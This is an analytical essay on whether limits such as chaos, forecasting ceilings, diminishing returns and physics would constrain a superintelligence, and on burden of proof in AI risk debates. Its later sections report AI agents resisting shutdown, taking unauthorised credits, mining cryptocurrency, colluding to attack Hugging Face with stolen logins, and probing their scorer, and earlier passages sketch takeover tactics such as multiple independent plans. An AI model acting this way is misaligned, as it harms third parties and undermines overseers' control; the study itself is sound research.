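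AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos limits how well a superintelligence could predict people. Parts of the brain behave chaotically, and small errors in a model of them can grow large in less than a second. A superintelligence therefore couldn't find the perfect words to say to someone by simulating their brain and testing phrases until one worked. It would have to rely on rules of thumb about behaviour, as people do, and AI Impacts thinks there may be a fairly low limit on how well it could manipulate them. The group accepts that much behaviour is still predictable, because the relevant parts of the brain may not be behaving chaotically or because the chaos has stable averages. The argument rules out some plans that depend on fine details, such as making a remark that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice and sets off a long chain of events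 ending in a takeover, but not simpler plans like bribery.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use a similar idea to argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, for which detailed prediction is impossible. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people using narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers this unlikely. It suggests that chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence, and notes that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself difficult. It thinks the argument shows that a superintelligence's advantage would be smaller than one might expect, but not that it would be close to zero.

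### Controlling what nobody can predict

An agent that can act on a chaotic system doesn't have to predict it far ahead to control it. For example, a machine could nudge a pinball after every bounce to bring it back within a millimetre of its planned path. The error would grow to about 5 millimetres by the next bounce, and the machine would correct it again, so the ball could follow the plan indefinitely. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* adds that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

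An agent can also protect itself against events it can't predict. An insurance company doesn't know which houses will burn down, but it can cover thousands of them and stay solvent. Similarly, an AI could prepare several plans without knowing which would work. If it had five independent plans, each with a 40 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 92 per cent.

Both methods are more useful to an agent that is already strong. An agent can control something only if it can reach it repeatedly, and the people it was trying to control would resist. It also has to survive its failures to insure itself. If people discovered one of the five plans, they would probably look for the other four, so the plans wouldn't be independent.

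*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that if chaos made superintelligence impossible, it would make people impossible too. An argument from chaos against superintelligence must also assume that humanity has already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. This is difficult to defend, because most people expect science to keep finding more. Chaos theory can show that a particular task has a ceiling, but finding out whether people are close to it requires evidence about that task.

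### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named two such tasks in their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their self-interest.

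Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some forecasting error is irreducible. Nobody can forecast a coin toss correctly more than half the time, and they think elections also have a large random element. Computers gain a great deal in chess by calculating quickly, but forecasting needs good data and training and relatively little calculation, so they expect a skilled team of people to get nearly all the accuracy available. They also count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so better AI may improve human forecasts as well as its own.

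*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes the claim approximately true by definition, because every advance in AI counts towards the human score. By about 2013, a person working with a chess computer had nothing to add, though chess players used to argue that the pair would always beat a computer alone. It also questions whether humans can tell how random the world is. Scores for predicting protein structures had stuck at about 40 per cent until AlphaFold raised them to about 90, which showed that the earlier limit lay in the people attempting the task rather than in the task itself.

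### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test the prediction fairly directly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bots' average score per question against the professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

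| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in the latest season was far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places in a ranking of all the bots and professionals. They held six of the top ten places, down from nine a season earlier.

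Other tournaments gave similar results. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in an open contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had already reported that AIs probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, says he now thinks the best language models are close to the best people on social and political questions. Less than a year earlier, in 2025, he had written that they couldn't compete.

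Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute's claim about superforecasters compares AIs that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that forecasters see the current prediction-market price on some ForecastBench questions and could simply copy it. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had beaten the price by more than luck could explain across so many tests. The two that came closest were an AI and the superforecasters' median forecast.

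So far these results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because AIs have caught up with the best people but haven't clearly passed them. The results would also fit if AIs were about to pass people. The bots went from far behind to level in about a year. If the limit is close to human performance, their scores should now stop rising, so a few more seasons would help to show which explanation is right. Market prices are also hard to beat, since they combine the knowledge of many traders, some of whom use AI. One developer of forecasting AIs turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, according to Hindustan Times. That suggests that some prices can be beaten, although the most successful of many traders could have an impressive record through luck.

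An AI that was only as accurate as the best human forecasters would still have other advantages. A team of superforecasters takes weeks to answer a question and costs thousands of dollars, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. An AI can read more news than they can, answer sooner, and work on many questions at once. Its developers can also make it forget recent events so that it can practise on old questions, which no person can do.

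But an AI trying to take power would need to forecast what would happen if it did one thing rather than another, whereas tournament questions are mostly about what will happen. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts thought in November 2026 that AIs were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. People who suspected an AI's plan would also change their own plans, while forecasting an election doesn't usually change its outcome.

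### Persuasion

The evidence of an AI advantage is stronger for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, some of whom took part several times. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of about 14 minutes, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

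The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AIs moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
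| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AIs' average.

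The AIs were more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. They replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AIs write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, the AIs were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. These slower AIs made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and whether the claims were true mattered little.

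This gives some support to both sides. At equal speed, the AIs showed no sign of superhuman skill at choosing words, as AI Impacts would expect. But an AI that is trying to win has no reason to slow down. Returns to speed also diminish. Tripling the number of claims was associated with an extra 4.2 points of persuasion, and if the pattern continued, the next 4 points would require more than 100 claims in one conversation, which few people would read in full.

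In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI increased it by about 21 pence. Participants gave up their own money, but giving a few pence to a charity they may already have liked is a weak test of whether an AI can get people to act against their own interests.

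Most of the effects wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to an AI about Save the Children were no more likely than others to give generously when they got a new bonus about four and a half months later. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, but the experiments didn't test this.

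They also did not test persuasion against prepared opposition. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, and nobody argued the other side. An AI that wanted a developer to disable a safeguard might have to persuade someone who knew it was an AI, had been warned about it, and could ask colleagues before deciding. But it might also have months to work on thousands of people and need only one to agree.

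### Would self-improvement slow down?

How far AIs surpass people also depends on how long they can keep improving themselves. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes that self-improving AIs would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks their improvement would slow well before then.

One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as at the start. If AIs replaced human researchers, they too would have only the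 harder ideas left to find.

Bottlenecks are another reason. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*k*)

times as fast. When *k* is 10, this is about 5.3. However large *k* gets, it never reaches 10. Research on AI may contain many such steps, including building chip factories and power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think that obstacles outside an AI system, which it can't remove by redesigning itself, would keep self-improvement from leading to superintelligence.

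Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

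Chess shows why linear gains can still matter. Elo points measure players' strength, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds of winning by about ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade is improving linearly, yet its odds against the same opponent go from even to 10 to 1 after one decade and 100 to 1 after two.

Gwern makes a similar point about small advantages that accumulate. In 2016 the best chess program was rated about 476 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. That gap implies that the program would win about 94 per cent of games against him, but about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches, because luck matters less over several games. An AI benefits from this effect only if it can recover from a loss. If a secret plan had 20 steps and discovery at any step would ruin it, a 94 per cent chance of avoiding discovery at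 each step would give the whole plan only a 29 per cent chance of success.

Brains may be another example of large effects despite diminishing returns. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Gwern suspects that each extra neuron added less than the one before, but people still came to dominate the planet.

### How fast returns diminish

Bostrom offers a simple equation for the speed of self-improvement:

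rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Suppose that the AI does all the work, so the effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. The outcome then depends on what happens to recalcitrance as *I* rises. If *I* starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of one unit a year, it takes this long to reach higher levels:

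| Recalcitrance | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls as 1/*I* | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Stays constant | 0.7 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Rises as *I* | 1 | 9 | 999 |
| Rises as *I*² | 1.5 | 49.5 | about 500,000 |

In the top row, intelligence becomes infinite after one year. Bostrom used this kind of growth in one of his illustrations, and supported it by noting that computer chips had improved rapidly under what he took to be roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort rose about 18-fold. He adds that fast growth often stops. In a well-known model from 1960, for example, the world's population becomes infinite in 2026.

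None of the rows has a ceiling, even when every improvement is harder than the last. Gwern points out that Naam's calculation produced one because it held computing power fixed. An AI that could buy, build or steal more computing power could keep improving, though with increasing difficulty. But if the difficulty rose as steeply as in the bottom row, the effect for anyone alive today would be almost the same as a ceiling.

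Evidence about current systems can help show which row is closest, but some common measures are of little use for this. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. Only Anthropic can count this, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If writing code took up 40 per cent of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast. A more useful measure would be how much each advance in AI speeds up the next one. If Naam is right that this feedback is still far too weak to sustain itself, AI research belongs in the lower half of the table. Even there, progress can stay fast for as long as people keep spending more on it.

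### Physical limits on computing

Computing also has physical limits. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations a second on roughly 1,000 watts, or about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation has to erase about 1,000 bits, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The chip uses about 170,000 times that, which leaves room for about 17 doublings in efficiency. Computers that avoided erasing information could in principle go below the limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

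The human brain doesn't seem to be near the limit either. AI Impacts cites an estimate that the brain's energy supply, about 20 watts, would allow at most 10²² to 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of how many the brain performs vary enormously, but one, scaled up from the computing needed to match the retina, is 10¹² to 10¹⁵. If that is roughly right, physics allows at least ten million times as much computing on the same energy.

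The speed of light limits how large a fast-thinking machine can be, but a computer 450 kilometres wide could exchange signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does. The fastest nerve signals travel at only about 100 metres a second and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time. Distant parts of a computer that performs three billion steps a second would still have to wait for each other, because light travels only 10 centimetres per step.

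Packing components more tightly will become harder long before chips reach Landauer's limit. Thorstad notes that engineers can push only so much energy through a chip before it overheats, and that the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Engineers can spread the work over more chips, but then they need more factories and power stations, which take years and billions of dollars to build. These constraints may hold AI back much sooner than the laws of physics do, but unlike those laws, an AI with enough money and time could overcome them.

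## What AI systems so far show about acquiring resources

Nobody can observe a superintelligence yet, but current AI systems have sometimes taken things that nobody gave them. Three questions help to show what such a case says about instrumental convergence:

- Did the system acquire something it had not been given, such as money, computing power, access or more time to run?
- Did it do so as a means to its task?
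- Did it stop once the task needed no more, or was the acquisition open-ended?

An agent that takes something for no purpose may be malfunctioning. If taking it helps with the task, the behaviour is instrumental in Omohundro's sense. But an agent that stops when it has enough is more like the cook with the egg than Bostrom's pi calculator.

### Models that kept working after a shutdown notice

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested whether language models would let a script switch them off in the middle of a task. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the models worked through a series of questions and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that some leading systems may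 resist shutdown in some situations, and that the tendency may be hard to remove.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that the experiment produced high rates of sabotage, but that a follow-up analysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) attributed much of it to ambiguous instructions. When a model is told both to finish the questions and to accept shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. Results also differed between models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* interprets most of the results from twelve of them as evidence against widespread resistance.

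A model that resisted shutdown during the maths quiz gained running time that nobody had given it and used it to continue the quiz. The experiment can't show whether the model would have tried to keep running after the last question. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates the claim that some systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist even when this would lead to existential catastrophe. The quiz result supports the first claim but is weak evidence for the second, because so little depends on the quiz.

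### Changing how useful the shortcut is

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models as agents that could run commands on a computer and see the results. They wrote seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running when its budget is short. It can ask for more money or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another task, it can interfere with the controls that are about to shut down its machine.

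Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, which makes 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, at a rate of about one run in six. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never took it. The rate depended heavily on the version:

| Version of the tasks | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
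| --- | --- |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with the agent under observation | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical and "existential" stakes | 3 |
| Rules vague, official route open | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The two versions that permit the shortcut differ only in whether it helps with the task. Agents used it in 17 runs when it helped and in 1 when it didn't, which is the clearest experimental evidence here that usefulness drives the behaviour. But an agent with permission isn't taking anything it wasn't given. Unauthorised use rose from 4 runs to 37 when the shortcut became the only way to finish. Even then, agents didn't use it in 173 of 210 runs, although some may have failed to find a way.

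Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 runs and found good evidence in 83 that the agent took the shortcut for the sake of the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had already opened the policy or another document that set the limit, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of the cases. Instructions still made a difference in a small follow-up with the Gemini models, where the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, or giving them an official way to report the obstacle each cut this to 4 of 18.

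In one run, a model called GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after doing what it could within the rules, and it took exactly that amount from another team. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 stopped at what its task needed, but one run can't establish a pattern, and such short tasks gave an agent little reason to hoard.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that usefulness is probably part of the cause. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user and warn that an agent's behavior alone doesn't reveal its goals.

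Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues check what the agent actually did to accounts, files and controls, which mostly avoids the disagreements that can arise when judges score what a model writes. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses an earlier test, InstrumentalEval, which has 76 tasks in six categories of instrumental behaviour. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off for instrumental behaviour. Two judges can disagree about the same response, so the paper also measures how often they agree.

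### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of an AI agent called ROME, describes an unstaged incident in which an agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used chips meant for training AI to mine cryptocurrency. The developers began investigating when a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but their records showed that the alerts coincided with episodes in which an agent was running code.

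The alerts recurred across several runs, but the developers give no rate and did not compare different instructions. They call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They also say that no prompt asked for the mining and that the tasks didn't require it. This makes "instrumental" hard to justify, because money is a means only for an agent that has a use for it, and the developers describe no such use. The agent might have misunderstood its task or repeated something from its training data. It is also unclear which model was responsible, because the account appears in a section about collecting training examples, for which the developers also ran other companies' models.

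An agent apparently diverted computing power that it had been given for another purpose. It is still unknown whether the agent did this as a means to some other goal, or whether it would have stopped by itself.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The largest case is from July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used other people's login details, copied private data and gained control of some of the company's servers.

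Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been using the message channel for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Most of the agents OpenAI started never used the channel, so this isn't the rate for all of them.

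The agents' instructions were to use only the intended flaw. By ExploitGym's authors' own estimate, this is impossible in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks. Agents with impossible tasks found another way to work out the secret strings, but they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject the answer. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. It used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most had several:

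| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of their analysis.

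The agents feared that a scorer would check how they got the strings, but OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have submitted the strings and passed. They kept gathering access after they had all they needed because they doubted that it would count. This resembles Bostrom's agent endlessly rechecking its paperclips. But such checking can end. At least one agent, already more than 90 per cent sure of its string, dropped a further experiment because it estimated a less than 5 per cent chance that the experiment would help and a more than 20 per cent chance that it would ruin the task.

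Some agents risked their own success, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn about the scorer. Several of these agents thought they had already failed. An agent that gives up its own run isn't preserving itself, although the sacrifice served an aim the group shared. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain this behavior.

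The agents' interest in infrastructure and login details comes closest to gathering resources, because both are useful for almost anything. The agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help but hoped to find something valuable. However, they all had the same kind of task and expected the same kind of scorer, so this doesn't show that agents with very different final goals would converge on the same behaviour.

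It is also unclear whether the agents would have stopped. Activity fell on 12 July, according to METR because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer and because a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, which the investigators can't explain. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. By the end of that day, some agents had gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems, and the investigators aren't sure what, if anything, the agents used those rights for.

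### Restraint, and other explanations

In the controlled tests, models usually showed restraint under ordinary conditions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also cite Hopman and colleagues (2026), who found that scheming was rare in realistic scenarios but that short prompts encouraging the model to act independently could change the results a great deal.

Agents showed much less restraint in the attack on Hugging Face. One recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another refused to delete or restart the company's servers but went on using login details it had no right to. A third asked the group before emailing the owner of a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one decided to continue anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators found only three to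 six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so.

Critics can attribute such behaviour to the prompts, to imitation or to badly designed tasks. Ambiguous prompts are a good explanation for much of the shutdown resistance, but a weaker one for agents that had read the policy or recognised that they were exceeding their task.

Imitation is plausible because language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that seize power. If the agents were acting out such stories, one would expect dramatic stakes to matter more than practical usefulness, but in the experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, practical usefulness mattered more. Models might still have taken the tests for fiction without saying so. Eleven transcripts showed clear signs that the model suspected a test, and in ten of those it didn't take the shortcut.

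Badly designed tasks explain much of what happened in July, since impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat. But this objection is partly consistent with Omohundro's view, because he would expect an agent to look for more resources when it couldn't succeed with the ones it had. Developers will also sometimes set impossible tasks by mistake. A better-designed test would have given the agents no reason to attack, but they might still have been willing to take what they thought they needed.

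Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes each agent as a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step. This is a good reason not to attribute a lust for power to the agents, but Omohundro's argument doesn't assume they have one.

### What a more capable system might do differently

The experiments and the July attack support the claim that some AI agents take resources without permission because they expect those resources to help with a task, especially when permitted methods fail. None of the cases shows an agent taking resources without limit, but this is weak evidence that agents would stop at some limit, because most of the tasks were short and outsiders or unexplained shutdowns ended the one long episode.

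Good behaviour in weak systems is also hard to interpret. As in the example based on Tarsney's work, today's agents have too little chance of a successful takeover to gain by trying, so they would leave people in charge even if they would take control as superintelligences.

A model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, which fits Thorstad's expectation that better training will bring fewer errors. But a model that took shortcuts 1 per cent of the time would still show none in 168 runs nearly one time in five. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from the same company, took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where some agents had days to work and hundreds of other agents to help them.

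In a more direct test of open-ended acquisition, researchers would let an agent finish its task, confirm that it had succeeded, and leave it running with more resources it could take. If it kept taking them, the task could no longer be the reason. If it stopped, that would be evidence of a limit at its current level of ability, but the researchers would not have given it a real chance to take control of the world.

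## Who carries the burden of proof

No experiment can safely test whether an AI would take over the world if it had a real chance. Without such a test, what people should assume depends on who carries the burden of proof. This burden is the duty to supply evidence, together with a rule for what to assume if nobody does. In a criminal court, the prosecution carries it, so the defendant goes free if neither side offers evidence.

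Arguments about AI often treat two burdens of proof as one. The first concerns what to believe, such as how likely a superintelligence is to displace people, and the second concerns what to do, such as whether a company should start its next training run before anyone knows how likely that is. A jury can acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty, because the law treats jailing an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one. Similarly, someone can think an AI catastrophe is unlikely and still want developers to show that their systems are safe.

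### What each claim has to show

| Claim | What its defenders must show | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every possible superintelligence would displace people | That no design is an exception | One possible exception |
| A superintelligence would displace people by default | That ordinary training tends to produce such goals | Evidence that ordinary training leaves room for people, even in very capable systems |
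| Displacement is likely enough to matter | A probability, and a response that it justifies | A much lower probability, or a response that does more harm than good |
| Limits rule out a dangerous AI | A ceiling below the ability needed to overpower people | One system above that ceiling |
| Limits might rule out a dangerous AI | That nobody has excluded such a ceiling | Proof that there is no such ceiling |

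An agent that prefers to be switched off refutes only the claim that every possible superintelligence would take resources without limit. The theorems about hard problems don't show that any technical limit is low enough to keep people safe.

The claims that technical limits might stop a superintelligence from taking resources without limit, and that a superintelligence might kill everyone, are both easy to defend because "might" is compatible with almost any probability, from 1 to 99 per cent. Neither claim justifies much until someone gives a probability. Anyone on either side who defends only "might" under questioning can't then assume "will" when arguing about policy.

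### From confidence in limits to a probability

Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that limits will prevent superintelligence, and gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if they don't. The limits fail with a probability of 10 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 per cent. Other inputs give other results:

| Confidence that limits prevent superintelligence | Catastrophe 5% likely if they don't | 20% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
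| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

The risk is proportional to how far the confidence in the left-hand column falls short of 100 per cent. Raising that confidence from 90 to 95 per cent halves the risk, just as cutting the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent would. If that chance stayed at 20 per cent, the person would have to be 99.5 per cent sure of the limits to get the risk down to one in a thousand.

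Even someone who relies on a theorem will find it hard to be that sure, because a proven theorem may not apply to the actual situation. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the limit it proves would prevent an AI from overpowering people, and a 50 per cent chance that something else would if that limit didn't, total confidence that people won't be overpowered is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90.

The calculation also assumes that nothing can go wrong if the limits hold. If weaker AIs still carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total rises from 2 to 2.9 per cent. The 20 per cent has to be the chance of catastrophe in a world where the limits have failed. People who picture today's chatbots when they choose that number will probably choose too low.

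Thorstad sets out a longer argument for the danger, from Carlsmith, which has six premises: by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost; they will have strong incentives to do so; aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways; the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and this will be an existential catastrophe. If each premise is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 26 per cent likely. At 50 per cent each, the figure falls to 1.6 per cent. Long chains like this can mislead, because splitting an argument into more steps can make any conclusion look improbable, and because the chain leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

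Whether a 2 per cent risk is "enough to matter" depends on what would be done about it. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a measure that cut the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would save 80 million lives on average, which would justify enormous expense. This holds only if the 2 per cent is a sound estimate rather than a made-up number.

### The case for burdening those who warn

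Thorstad thinks that a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a correspondingly strong argument, especially now that governments act on such worries. He notes that in 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, convened a summit on existential risks from AI, and that in 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at those risks. Doubts about the danger also affect how much people should do about poverty, global health and climate change instead. Thorstad thinks that to meet the burden of proof, defenders would have to say more about how an AI is built, how it learns and what training it gets.

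Milder measures need weaker arguments, however, so a duty to report accidents needs much less support than a worldwide ban. A strong argument also needn't show that the risk is high, since good reasons to put it at 2 per cent could justify substantial measures. Thorstad's demand is hardest to meet for people who want drastic measures but can offer only a chain of plausible steps.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables instead of evidence. They want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that people can test it now, though they agree it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence. They compare the situation to a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be generous or planning to poison everyone, and her colleagues would see the same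 thing either way, but without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning theory is implausible. Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody.

Yudkowsky and Soares list real cases of misbehaviour, including a model that resorted to blackmail, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks and one that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, so they count against the theory that AIs have alien motives. The distinction matters less than it seems to, because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be a disaster too, as a commenter on the essay points out.

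A weakness of the cookie comparison is that office workers know from long experience that poisonings are rare, whereas nobody has any experience of AIs far stronger than people. Another commenter adds that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. If that means good behaviour by today's AIs can't count against the theory, it can't support the theory either.

Who carries the burden of proof therefore depends largely on whether useful evidence will arrive in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers get only one try, because they can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, and the methods must then work on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they think AIs will spend time at a similar level, where people can find and fix problems.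 If so, it is reasonable to ask those who warn to wait for evidence. The attack on Hugging Face, eight months after the essay, partly supported each side. Agents did serious damage that nobody had authorised, but people noticed and tightened their controls. The agents' interest in their scorer also resembles the reward hacking that Barnett and colleagues already considered a plausible risk.

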